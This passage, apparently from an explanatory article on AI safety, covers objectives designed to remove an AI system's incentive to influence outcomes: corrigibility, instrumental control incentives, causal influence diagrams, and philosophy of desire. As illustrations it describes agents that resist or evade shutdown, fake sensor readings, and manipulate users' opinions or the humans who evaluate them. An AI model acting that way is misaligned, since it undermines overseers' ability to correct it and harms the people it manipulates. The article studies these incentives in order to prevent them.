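# AI objectives that exclude the system's own influence on outcomes

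## What it means to exclude a system's own influence

Engineers direct many artificial intelligence (AI) systems by giving them an objective, a function that scores their actions or the results of those actions. If the score depends on results, a system that is good at raising it has an incentive to bring about high-scoring results. This includes an incentive to influence whatever stands between its actions and those results, which can include people. AI safety researchers have proposed several ways of writing objectives or training systems to remove some or all of this incentive. The proposals range from systems that only make predictions to agents that act in the world but gain nothing by preventing their own shutdown.

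Suppose an office heating system is instructed to have the room at 20 °C by noon. It can run the heater, but it can also lock out the employee who tends to open the window around eleven, or shine a hot lamp on the thermometer. The instruction allows all three. Locking out the employee does help warm the room. The lamp only raises the thermometer's reading, so it improves the system's score only if the score is based on that reading. But a score has to come from some instrument, and in an office it would probably be the thermometer.

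### How an objective ranks actions

A *state* is a description of the whole situation at one moment, including the temperature, the position of the window, where the employee is, and what the thermometer shows. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), a paper on AI agents that accept changes to their goals, also includes the agent's own goal in the state, because the goal is stored in physical hardware that somebody could alter. An *action* is anything the system can do in a state. A *policy* is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a set of probabilities for choosing among several actions. A *reward* is a number that scores a single step, and *utility* is a number that scores the whole result. In a task with many steps, utility is usually the sum of the rewards, often with later rewards counting for less.

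Since actions have uncertain results, the standard way to rank policies is by *expected utility*:

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid \pi)\, U(o)$$

Here π is a policy, *o* is a possible outcome, *P*(*o* | π) is the probability that the policy leads to that outcome, and *U*(*o*) is the outcome's utility. A policy's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose a room at 20 °C at noon has utility 10 and a colder room has utility 0. Running the heater works on 80% of mornings, because on the others the employee lets the cold in, so its expected utility is 8. Running the heater and locking the employee out works on 98% of mornings, so its expected utility is 9.8. Locking the employee out is therefore the better policy, and it would be even if it raised the probability of success by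 only a tenth of a percentage point. The objective doesn't mention the employee, so this result doesn't depend on any hostility toward them.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, rank policies by this formula, using a score that depends only on the outcome. They call such a score consequentialist and contrast it with objectives that score the actions themselves, such as how closely they copy what a person would do. They explain that scoring outcomes is attractive because a designer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. An objective that scored each action would need a person or a set of examples to supply the right actions.

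But if "outcome" can mean the entire history of the morning, the lockout is part of the outcome and the objective can penalise it. Marklund and colleagues allow this, and in some of their examples an outcome is a long sequence of observations. A narrower *pure-outcome objective* scores only the resulting state of the world and ignores how, or by whom, it came about. The online post *Consequentialism & corrigibility* gives the example of "the humans will remain in control", which is not a ranking of end states. The nearest end state is "the humans will ultimately wind up in control", and a system could reach that by disempowering everyone now and handing power back much later. In the office, "the employee was free to open the window all morning" is also a fact about the morning that nobody could establish by inspecting the room at noon.

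The narrow notion is needed alongside objectives over histories because any behaviour is optimal for some preference over histories, a point the same post takes from an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah. Knowing only that a system has such a preference is therefore not enough to predict anything about what it will do. Claims that a certain kind of goal leads to a certain kind of influence have to be about a narrower class of goals.

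There is also a gap between what designers care about and what they write down. Marklund and colleagues model it as two functions, the designer's true reward and a *proxy* that the agent optimises instead. The thermometer reading is a proxy for warmth, just as the number of tests passed is a proxy for good software. *Defining AI wireheading* uses "wireheading" only for cases where an AI exploits this gap by taking control of the measuring system instead of improving the property it measures. The lamp on the thermometer is therefore wireheading, but the lockout isn't, because it serves the designers' actual wish for a warm room, though by a method they would reject.

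An engineer who foresees the lockout can forbid it, but banning methods one at a time doesn't remove the system's reason for interfering with the employee. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that when one way of reaching a future state is blocked, the next-best way is often a very similar one that is still available. If the heating system is forbidden to lock the door, it could instead book the employee into a meeting on another floor at eleven.

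### No reason, a reason against, and no influence

An engineer who wants a system to leave the window alone could mean at least three things. The system might have no reason to influence the window, it might have a reason *not* to, or it might not influence the window, whatever its reasons. People easily confuse these, but each can hold while the other two fail.

Suppose the window opens onto an indoor atrium at the same temperature as the room. Its position then doesn't affect the noon reading, so the system gains nothing by moving the window or getting the employee to move it, and nothing in the objective discourages it from doing so. But the heater makes the room stuffy, and the employee opens the window for air. This is *incidental influence*, an effect that played no part in the system's choice of action.

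Now suppose the window faces a cold street, and the engineers deduct 1 point whenever the system causes it to move. The deduction gives the system a reason not to touch the window. But shutting it raises the chance of a warm room from 80% to 98%, which is worth 1.8 points. The system therefore shuts the window despite the deduction, because its reason to influence the window is stronger than its reason not to.

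In the remaining case, there is no deduction and the window's motor is jammed that morning. The system sends the command to close the window, but the window doesn't move. The system did not influence the window, even though it had reason to and no reason to refrain.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a paper on intention in AI agents, restates a counterfactual test from earlier work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner: an agent intends to influence something if it would be content to switch to another policy were the same effect guaranteed to happen anyway. If the street window were guaranteed to stay shut, the heating system could stop locking the employee out without lowering its score, so it locks the employee out to keep that window shut. But the system would still have to run the heater even if the atrium window were guaranteed to open, because opening that window isn't why it runs the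 heater. The test helps to sort real cases by picking out *instrumental influence*, which a system exerts because it helps with the score.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) bases a formal condition, the instrumental control incentive, on the same idea. An agent has an instrumental incentive to control a variable when affecting it through the agent's own decision is a means to gain utility. The paper explicitly excludes side effects, so an agent may have no incentive to control a variable even if every optimal policy pushes it in the same direction.

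In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) aim to remove an agent's incentive to influence something, which they distinguish from getting the agent to try not to influence it or to keep it constant. Keeping it constant can be the worst of these options. For example, a heating system that must keep the window as it is now has a new reason to stop the employee from opening it.

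Farquhar and colleagues use a toy world to compare their approach with penalties. An agent scores 10 if it reaches an ice-cream cone by the short path and 1 if it goes the long way round, because the ice cream melts. A person is standing on the short path, next to a river, and the best-scoring policy is to barge them into the water. A penalty of 11 for barging prevents this, since 10 − 11 is less than 1, but a penalty of 8 leaves a score of 2, so the agent would still barge. The penalty therefore works only if the designer has thought of barging and has set the penalty higher than anything the agent could gain by it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this is easy in their toy world. They are concerned about things like a person's political beliefs, where few designers could say which changes deserve a penalty and how large it should be. Designers don't have to decide this if the agent gains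 nothing by changing the beliefs.

The drawback is that incidental influence remains. Farquhar and colleagues simulated content recommendation with users who became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. Even a policy that picked topics at random shifted the users' preferences somewhat. Removing the system's incentive to influence users reduced this drift but could not eliminate it. Their approach makes a system safe only where unintended effects are unlikely to do harm. They call this property stability, and they say that proving it for a given system is an open problem.

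### Which influence to exclude

Any useful system affects the world. A heating system, for example, has to warm the room. Designers therefore have to decide which kinds of influence the system should have no incentive to exert.

Designers could try to exclude all of a system's influence. The heating system would then become a forecaster, which estimates the probability that the room will reach 20 °C while a person works the heater. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a general system of this sort in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They distinguish honestly predicting the consequences of actions from making predictions in order to influence what happens, and they call a predictor disinterested when it has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. Its answers still have effects. An employee who reads that the room will probably be cold may shut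 the window, and the predictor may foresee this. The aim is for it never to choose an answer for the sake of such an effect. Most users will want more than forecasts, so Bengio and colleagues would have separate, auditable software take any actions a task requires. Their safety argument covers the predictor but does not establish whether an agent built around it is safe.

A less drastic choice is to let the system act but exclude its influence through one variable. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that earns reward when a user clicks. Emotional users may be easier to predict, so posts that stir strong emotions can raise the click rate by changing the user. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but still earns reward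 for finding posts that suit the opinions the user already has. This fails if the model has learned from preferences that earlier posts changed, because it must predict what the *original* user would click. Farquhar and colleagues use the term *delicate state* for something, such as the user's preferences, that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation. In the office example, the delicate state might be the employee's own decision about the window.

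Alternatively, designers could exclude only the system's influence over its own correction. Suppose a system's objective is 20 °C at noon, but a manager may walk in at ten and reset the target to 16 °C. The system has a reason to keep the manager away from the controls. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it is not motivated to prevent, or to provoke, correction or shutdown by the people entitled to order it. An example in Hudson's paper shows why the definition includes provoking. An agent on a grid heads for a target across a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and elsewhere on the grid is a button that disables such requests. Left alone, the agent does best by refusing to shut down. If refusal is forbidden, the agent still has a reason to avoid shutdown, so it does best by taking a detour to press the button first. If accepting shutdown earns a reward, the agent has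 a new reason to seek shutdown requests, and it does best by triggering ones that nobody would otherwise have made.

A narrower exclusion lets the system do more work, but choosing the right thing to exclude then matters more. For example, a heating system with no incentive to sway the employee's decision may still have an incentive to keep the manager out.

### The objective as written and the goal as learned

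A trained system may not end up pursuing the objective its designers wrote. Training adjusts a system until its behaviour scores well on the training cases, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour on those cases. If the heating system trains only on mornings when the window stays shut and the thermometer works, "make the room warm", "make the thermometer read 20" and "run the heater until noon" all score perfectly. They lead to different behaviour on the first morning when someone opens the window.

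A system may learn the wrong goal even when its designers specified the goal properly. Hudson lists this as a reason for wanting to correct a system later, separate from mistakes in the specification and changes in what people want. Bengio and colleagues put more weight on this problem. They trace the main worries about misaligned AI to "implicit agency", which is goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified, and they identify two likely sources of it. Systems that learn to imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and further training that rewards answers for pleasing human evaluators favours answers that manipulate the evaluators.

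The opposite mismatch is also possible. If the heating system never controlled a door lock in training, it may have learned a goal that concerns only the heater, even though the written objective would reward a lockout. Experiments are needed to measure how often trained systems go wrong in either direction.

This limits what a proof about an objective can establish. An instrumental control incentive, as Everitt and colleagues define it, is a property of all optimal policies for an objective. An engineer who shows that an objective creates no such incentive over the employee learns what an ideal optimiser of that objective would have no reason to do. The result applies to the trained system in the office only to the extent that the system behaves like such an optimiser. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the objective and the trained system separately. They first argue that their training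 target is honest. They then argue, on different grounds, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor along the way, which requires further assumptions about how training moves through the space of possible predictors.

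## Wanting a state of affairs and being motivated to bring it about

The proposals for removing a system's reason to influence something all require the system to keep a goal about the world but lose some of the usual motive to achieve it. Philosophers have long asked whether people can want something in this way, and their answers help show what an engineer would have to build.

### Wish and choice

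Aristotle distinguishes wish from choice in the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. People can wish for the impossible, such as never dying, or for something they cannot affect, as when a spectator wishes that a particular athlete would win. But they choose only what they think they can bring about by their own efforts. Aristotle adds that wish mainly concerns ends, such as being healthy, while choice concerns the things that will make us healthy.

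The spectator therefore wants a state of affairs but has no motive to bring it about. However, the spectator in this example also has no way to influence the race, so it remains unclear whether they would be motivated to act if somebody showed them how to trip the other runners.

Immanuel Kant argues in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it that are in their power, so far as reason governs what they do. He thinks this follows from what willing is, because willing a result involves thinking of oneself as its cause. On this view, someone who says they want a warm room but won't walk over to the heater only wishes for one.

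Kant's principle demands less than maximising expected utility does. Locking the employee out of the office isn't necessary for a warm room, since the heater is usually enough. A person could therefore will the warm room in Kant's sense and leave the employee alone, even though locking the employee out has higher expected utility.

In a footnote to the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant argues that even a hopeless wish involves some striving to produce its object. He cites people who pray to avert disasters they cannot escape.

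### Desire as a disposition to act

Many philosophers have defined desire by its effect on action, usually as a disposition to act. A disposition is a tendency that shows itself only under the right conditions, as sugar's solubility does in water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". This is too strict as a definition, because someone can crave a mango when there are none in the house and still not be willing to go shopping.

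The simplest version says that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This wrongly implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. The *motivational theory* of desire therefore says that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Michael Smith is one of its best-known defenders. The theory still has trouble with a tennis player who doesn't want to double-fault, but who believes that a certain serve will produce a double fault and then hits that serve out of nerves.

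*Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) observes that most philosophers since Hume have assumed some version of this theory, though few have defended it in detail. Standard models of decision-making in economics also rest on it. The paper connects the theory with a common metaphor, *direction of fit*, on which a belief that doesn't match the world should change, whereas if a desire doesn't match the world, the world should change. On the usual reading, the person with the desire should act to change it. But this adds to the metaphor, because "the world should be different" leaves open who, if anyone, should change it.

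Some desires seem to come without any disposition to bring about what is desired. A person might wish never to have been born. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder imagines an ancient Greek mathematician who badly wants π to be irrational. It already is, and nobody could change that. A theorist who holds that desires are dispositions to act can reply that these are mere wishes, or that the disposition exists even here, because the mathematician *would* act if he somehow came to believe that acting would help.

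### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson describes the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and care deeply about the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, but their bodies make any behaviour impossible. They can't even perform mental acts, such as deliberately picturing a snowfall, and they know that they cannot affect the weather. Strawson holds that they can still want the sun to come out. If he is right, wanting something is not the same as being disposed to act for it.

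Smith answered Strawson in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998). The defence of the motivational theory is that the Watchers do have the disposition to act and lack only the conditions that would trigger it. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker develop a detailed version in a chapter of *The Nature of Desire* (eds. Lauria and Deonna, 2017). They imagine a Watcher, Wendy, who strongly favours snow and dislikes rain. If Wendy could picture things at will and believed that picturing snow would help to bring snow, she would picture it. If she believed instead that picturing rain would help to bring rain, she would not picture rain. Neither situation can ever arise, so on the standard logic of such conditionals it is trivially true both that she would picture snow in the first and that she would picture rain in the second. Döring and Eker reject that logic because the statement about snow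 seems true and the one about rain seems false. They attribute the difference to Wendy's current psychology and conclude that she already has a disposition to act, though it can never show itself.

Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, replies that if the triggering conditions can be this generous, everyone has every disposition. He would already be disposed to create universes, because he would create them if someone first turned him into a god intent on doing so. He accepts Strawson's earlier proposal that the triggering conditions can't include turning a thing into an agent. Without that limit, a pile of chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would do so if somebody first assembled it into a person.

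Milligan then adds his own limit, which is that the triggering conditions can't include changes in the agent's beliefs about which outcomes are desirable or which acts would help bring them about. Otherwise Gandhi would count as having had a disposition to mass murder, since he would have tried it if he had come to think it desirable and had the opportunity. That describes how Gandhi would have had to change before acquiring the disposition. At most, he had a disposition to form a disposition. Smith, whom Milligan cites on this point, considered that distinction a quibble in this context.

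The Gandhi example is persuasive about changes in values, because a Gandhi who approved of murder would be a different sort of man. It is much less persuasive about beliefs about means. If a thirsty visitor learns there is a tap in the next room and goes to it, we explain this by the thirst the visitor already had. Milligan could say that the visitor was disposed all along to look for water but had no disposition to walk into that room. That description is coherent, but it doesn't make the visitor's behaviour any less predictable.

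Milligan also gives a gentler example than the Watchers, a man who hopes that his best friend is right about the chemistry of a substance on a distant planet. He wants the planet to be that way for his friend's sake. He has no interest of his own in the planet, knows of nothing he could do about it, and need not feel frustrated. Milligan contrasts him with the bereaved, who want a dead person back and are also helpless. But grief usually disposes people to act, though in ways that could never bring the person back.

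Döring and Eker have a further reason for denying that the Watchers *desire* anything. They hold that people can't desire something if they believe that nothing they could do, in any possible situation, would contribute to it. They can only wish for it, as Aristotle's spectator wishes for the victory. But on Döring and Eker's view, a wish involves a disposition to act as much as a desire does, and differs only in that the wisher lacks the thought that some action might help.

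Information alone could therefore close the gap. Ashwell (2014) suggests that recent work on dispositions may undermine some assumptions behind the objections to such theories. But the dispute over the Watchers is partly about how freely to use the word "disposition", which no new fact about them would settle.

### Pleasure, goodness and learning

Philosophers who side with Strawson need another account of what wanting is. Strawson ties it to being pleased if something comes about and unhappy if it doesn't. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that the Watchers defeat the dispositional view but finds little argument in Strawson for his own account.

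In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies defines desiring something as being disposed to feel pleasure when one imagines it, or displeasure when one imagines its absence. He refers to imagining rather than believing, as Strawson's account does, because some desires disappear once one believes they will be satisfied. One of his characters wants to watch an obscure sport again, but only while she is unsure whether she ever will. If she learned that she was about to, she would lose interest and so feel no pleasure at the news, but she still enjoys imagining it.

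On this theory, the Watchers want sunshine because they enjoy imagining it. Motivation usually accompanies desire but isn't part of what desire is. Smithies illustrates this with David Lewis's "madman", who feels pain just as other people do, but whose crossed psychological wiring makes him keep his hand over a flame. Smithies says the madman wants the pain to stop and has good reason to stop it, but isn't motivated to. An obvious objection is that people want some things only as a means. A man whose car has broken down may want to walk a long way in the heat for beer without finding the idea of the walk at all pleasant. Smithies answers by distinguishing pleasure in something for its own sake from pleasure in it as a means.

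The *evaluative theory* says that to desire something is to believe that it is good or to have it appear good. This also allows desire without motivation, since someone can think sunshine good and have no inclination to do anything about it. The theory's best-known support is Warren Quinn's case of a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want music or news, and he sees nothing good in having the radios on. Quinn's supporters conclude that this is the reverse case, a motive without a desire.

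Döring and Eker doubt that this helps the evaluative theory, because the man's behaviour would be no less bizarre if he also believed that turning on radios was good in itself. They add that regarding something as good isn't enough for desire, because a person can think it would have been good for Mozart to live into his seventies without desiring it. It isn't necessary either, since someone in a business meeting may want to tell an offensive joke while seeing nothing good in telling it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis argued that equating desires with beliefs about goodness leads to inconsistencies within decision theory, because rational people revise the two differently. Pineda-Oliva objects in *Defending the motivational theory of desire* that people stop desiring what they believe they already have, but don't stop thinking it good.

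Schroeder's own theory is that a creature desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. In humans, he locates this in the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system. The theory doesn't define desire in terms of action, pleasure or judgments of value, so a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires, provided it could represent things and learn in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the least intuitive of the theories it covers, since nobody acquires the idea of desire by hearing about reward-based learning. It is also the closest of them to how engineers train AI systems.

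These theories disagree about whether a machine could want anything. If the hedonic theory is right, a machine without feelings wants nothing. But it could still behave like the man with the radios, and a heating system that locked an employee out of the office would do the same harm whether or not it took pleasure in it. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes wanting something in the behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from wanting it in the richer sense of being genuinely attracted to it. The behavioural sense is the one that matters for predicting what a system will influence.

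### When the agent can act

The Weather Watchers cannot do anything, whereas an AI system may control a heater, a door lock and a messaging account, and may be able to find uses for them that nobody taught it. So the example of the Watchers could show that wanting an outcome is different from being motivated to bring it about, without giving any reason to expect a capable machine to have one without the other.

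If Döring and Eker are right, Wendy's desire for snow would move her to picture snow as soon as she had the power to picture things and believed that picturing snow helps. Smithies thinks that Watchers who came to believe in the power of prayer would have a reason to pray for sunshine but might still not be moved to do it. His one example of an agent who is able to act and still has this gap between desire and motivation is the madman, who is irrational. An engineer couldn't use that kind of gap, because a heating system wired like the madman would cool the room when it should warm it.

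Milligan's limit on beliefs about means also offers little reassurance. Suppose a heating system has no information about the door lock. By Milligan's standard, it has no disposition to lock the employee out, only a disposition to acquire that disposition. But if the system searches for ways to keep the room warm, it may find the lock and later use it, and the engineer needs to know beforehand that this could happen.

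Self-passive desires are a better candidate for a gap between desire and motivation in an agent that is both able and rational. Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, gives the example of a parent who wants a child to pass her exams on her own. The parent could write the child's coursework, but that would defeat the desire, so the desire gives no motive to help. Wall describes an apparent problem for the motivational theory, which holds that wanting something disposes a person to bring it about. On that theory the parent should be disposed to act, but acting would prevent what the parent wants. Wall argues that close attention to the content of such desires removes the problem.

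Döring and Eker give a similar diagnosis of another example of Schroeder's, in which someone wants a committee to decide in their favour without their having to intervene. The desire removes this person's motive to intervene but creates other motives. They will refrain from lobbying the committee, and if a well-connected uncle plans to make phone calls on their behalf, they will ask him not to.

The uncle example works only if the desire also rules out help from relatives. Someone who just wanted to be spared the effort could let the uncle phone. This difference matters when an engineer tries to write a self-passive objective. Suppose the heating system scores well only if the room is warm at noon *and* nobody has interfered with the employee's decision about the window. The system gains nothing by locking the employee out, but it gains by stopping a colleague from coming over to complain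 about the draught, so it might lock the colleague out. If the objective rules out only the system's own interference, the system no longer has that motive to stop the colleague, but it still has a reason not to interfere itself, as the parent has a reason not to write the coursework.

So someone can want an outcome without being motivated to bring it about, even when they are able to. In the parent's case, the lack of motivation comes from what the parent wants.

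### Good news and effective action

Decision theory has a precise version of wanting without motivation. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey assigns a *desirability* to any proposition, including ones that nobody can make true:

$$\mathrm{des}(p) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid p)\, U(o)$$

Here *P*(*o* | *p*) is the probability of outcome *o* given that *p* is true. Desirability measures how welcome the news of *p* would be. If a Weather Watcher gives snow a utility of 10 and no snow a utility of 0, the desirability of snow is 10, whether or not the Watcher can do anything. If the Watcher is already certain of snow, hearing about it adds no information, so the desirability of snow equals that of the situation the Watcher already expects. This fits the idea, which Lauria and Deonna trace to Plato, that one cannot desire what one already has.

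Jeffrey used the same quantity for choosing actions. He treated an act as a proposition that the agent can make true, and recommended the act with the highest desirability. Allan Gibbard and William Harper objected in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). An act can be evidence for a good outcome without doing anything to produce it. They proposed to rank acts by their *causal efficacy* instead:

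$$EU_c(a) = \sum_{o} P(a \mathbin{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} o)\, U(o)$$

The term *P*(*a* □→ *o*) is the probability that *o* would result if the agent did *a*. In the usual account of expected utility, the phrase "leads to" could mean either this probability or Jeffrey's conditional probability.

Suppose one Watcher grows an arm. Air pressure is low on half of all days, but the Watcher cannot sense it. Snow falls on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. Low pressure also affects the Watcher's nerves, so it raises its arm on 80% of low-pressure days and 20% of other days. Raising the arm tires the Watcher and lowers its score by 1 point. It has no effect on the weather.

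On a day when the Watcher raises its arm, the probability of low pressure is 80%, so the probability of snow is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. On a day when the arm stays down, the same calculation gives 26%. But if the Watcher decided whether to raise its arm, the probability of snow would be 50% either way, because the decision wouldn't change the pressure.

| | Raise the arm | Keep still |
|---|---|---|
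| Probability of snow, given the act | 74% | 26% |
| Desirability (news value) | 7.4 − 1 = 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Probability that snow would result from the act | 50% | 50% |
| Expected utility by causal efficacy | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 |

Raising the arm is much the better act if acts are ranked by news value, but it wastes 1 point if they are ranked by efficacy. Lewis objected in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981) that ranking acts by news value recommends *managing the news*, which means doing something because it would be a good sign, even though it does nothing to bring about the good thing. Gibbard and Harper give an example with bad news, in which King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. Unjust acts don't cause revolts in their story, but kings who lack charisma commit more of them and also face more revolts. Sending for her would be a sign that he lacks charisma, but it wouldn't make a revolt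 more likely, so fear of revolt gives him no reason to hold back.

Defenders of news value have replied that such cases are less damaging than they look. Suppose the Watcher can feel the urge to raise its arm, much as people feel a sneeze coming, and that low pressure affects the arm only through this urge. Once the Watcher knows whether it has the urge, raising the arm tells it nothing more about the pressure, so both rules recommend keeping still. This reply, which Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s, depends on the agent knowing enough about its own inclinations. The defenders also cite Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that the player would leave a smaller, visible sum behind. People who follow news value leave the small sum and usually find the million. Gibbard and Harper accept that these people end up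 richer, but think the predictor is rewarding irrationality.

The two rules agree on most everyday acts, because causing a good outcome is also good news about it. A heating system that ranked actions by news value would still run the heater and lock the employee out, so swapping one rule for the other does not generally remove a motive for influence. But the Watcher example does separate the value an agent places on snow from what it does about snow, since the Watcher's utilities are 10 and 0 in every row of the table, while whether it raises its arm depends on the rule.

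### Three places to put the gap

A utility function only ranks outcomes. Motivation comes from whatever turns that ranking into action. If a utility function assigns 10 to one outcome and 0 to another, an engineer could give those numbers to a program that picks the act most likely to cause the first outcome. The engineer could also give them to a program that only prints which outcome ranks higher, and that program would do nothing to bring the outcome about.

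Many economists would object to separating wanting an outcome from being motivated to bring it about. They treat a utility function as a summary of an agent's choices, so an agent that never chose snow over anything couldn't have a utility for it. On that reading, the ranking already includes the motivation. But an engineer usually writes the objective first and then builds or trains something to act on it, and so can change one without changing the other.

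The gap between wanting an outcome and being motivated to bring it about could be built into the content of the goal, as with the parent who wants a child to pass unaided. An objective might count a warm room only if the heater warmed it, so warmth gained by influencing the employee would not count. The engineer then has to describe the excluded influence well enough for the objective to exclude it.

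Alternatively, the engineer could keep the goal and change the rule for comparing actions. Suppose a manager comes in to reset the target temperature on 30% of mornings, and the system could cut this to zero by jamming the door. If the rule fixes the chance of a reset at 30% for every action, the system sees no gain in jamming the door, even though it still ranks 20 °C above every other temperature. The drawback is that the system plans with a figure it may know to be false.

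The last place to put the exclusion is the *training signal*. If trainers score a heating plan before anyone carries it out, they never reward it for its actual effect on the employee. If Schroeder is right that desires are whatever drives reward-based learning, scoring plans this way changes what the system wants. Otherwise it changes only what training reinforces, and the trainers still have to find out what the system learned.

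## How a goal about outcomes gives a system reason to influence them

Before engineers can remove a system's reason to influence something, they have to find out whether it has one. They often can't tell from the wording of the objective. Suppose a news app's recommender scores a point whenever a user clicks on the article it recommends. The user's opinions aren't part of the objective, but the recommender may score better if it changes them. That depends on whether recommendations affect opinions and opinions affect clicks, so researchers start by drawing a diagram of causes and effects.

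*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) presents this kind of analysis as an imperfect way to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing how the agent works inside. The paper assumes only that the agent is smart enough to do what helps it reach its goals.

### Drawing the recommender

A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. A square *decision node* stands for the agent's choice. Round *chance nodes* stand for things the agent doesn't choose directly, such as the weather or a user's mood. A diamond-shaped *utility node* stands for what the objective scores. Decision analysts first used these diagrams to help people make better decisions, and AI researchers later used them to study the incentives of machines.

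An arrow into a chance node or a utility node means that the node at the arrow's start directly affects the node at its end. An arrow into a decision node, often dotted, means that the agent knows the value of the node at the arrow's start when it decides. No arrow leaves a utility node, and the arrows never form a cycle.

The recommender's diagram, adapted from Everitt and colleagues, has a decision node for the article at the top of the user's feed. One chance node is the user's *original opinion*, before they opened the app. An arrow runs from it to the user's browsing history, and a dotted arrow runs from the history to the decision, because the recommender sees the history when it picks an article. Another chance node is the user's *current opinion*, after they have seen the headline, with arrows from the original opinion and the article. The utility node is the click, with arrows from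 the article and the current opinion. The article can therefore affect the click directly, by being interesting, or indirectly, by influencing the user's current opinion.

The arrows show only what can affect what. To calculate anything, an engineer has to give each chance and utility node a rule that sets its value from the nodes pointing to it and some randomness. The diagram and these rules together are called a *structural causal influence model*. The decision node has no rule until the agent adopts a policy.

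Suppose the recommender has two articles to choose from. The headline of article A leaves opinions alone, and users click on it 60% of the time. The headline of article B makes the user's opinion extreme half the time. Users who keep their original opinion click on B 50% of the time, and users with an extreme opinion click on it 90% of the time. The overall click rate for B is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.7$$

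A recommender that maximises clicks will show headline B, which gets clicks 70% of the time, rather than headline A, which gets them 60% of the time. If headlines couldn't change anyone's opinion, B would get clicks only 50% of the time and the recommender would show A. So it picks B because B shifts readers' opinions.

### The instrumental control incentive

In an online post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the instrumental control incentive by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through a particular variable, and the other affects the world in every other way. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable if changing the first copy would change the agent's utility.

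In the example, the recommender's optimal choice is article B. Suppose the user sees B, but their opinion develops as if they had seen A. They would keep their original opinion and click 50% of the time instead of 70%. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's current opinion.

The formal definition compares the same two numbers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}]$$

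Here π\* is an optimal policy and "pa" is what the agent observes when it decides. *X*<sub>d</sub> is the value that the variable *X* would take if the agent made some other decision *d*. The left side is the expected utility when *X* takes that value but everything else happens as it would under π\*. The right side is the ordinary expected utility of π\*. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy, the two sides differ for some decision *d* and some observation that could occur. If *X* is the current opinion and *d* is showing article A, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.7.

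Checking a diagram for this incentive is quick and requires no numbers. An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on *X* only if a *directed path* (a chain of arrows that all point forwards) runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node. The chain article → current opinion → click is such a path. No such path passes through the original opinion, because the recommender's choice of article cannot affect what the user thought beforehand.

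If no chain of arrows leads from the decision to *X*, then *X* has the same value whatever the agent decides, so replacing it with *X*<sub>d</sub> changes nothing. If no chain leads from *X* to a utility node, the replacement may change *X* but not the utility. In both cases, the two sides of the formula are equal.

A path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, however. Suppose users clicked on article A 80% of the time, whatever their opinions. The recommender would then show A, and it would have no instrumental control incentive on users' opinions because they would make no difference to its score. But the diagram would be the same as before, because headline B could still change opinions and opinions would still affect clicks on B.

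Everitt and colleagues therefore say that a diagram *admits* an incentive, meaning that at least one model with those arrows has it. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, explains that such a test is reliable if it is sound and complete. It is *sound* if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no model with that diagram has it. It is *complete* if it rules out the incentive whenever the arrows alone are enough to do so. The directed-path test is both. An engineer who finds no path can therefore rule out the incentive, provided the diagram is right, but one who finds a path needs to know more about the model's numbers to tell whether the incentive is present.

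That proviso matters because if the engineers never thought that a headline could sway anyone, they would leave out the arrow from the article to the current opinion, and the test would wrongly clear the recommender. Doing without a causal diagram wouldn't avoid the problem either. Carey and colleagues cite an argument by Miller and others that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions.

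The test also gives only a yes-or-no result. A shift in opinion that raises the click rate by 20 percentage points gets the same result as one that raises it by a thousandth of a point, although an engineer would care much more about the larger shift.

### What an agent would like to affect, and what it affects anyway

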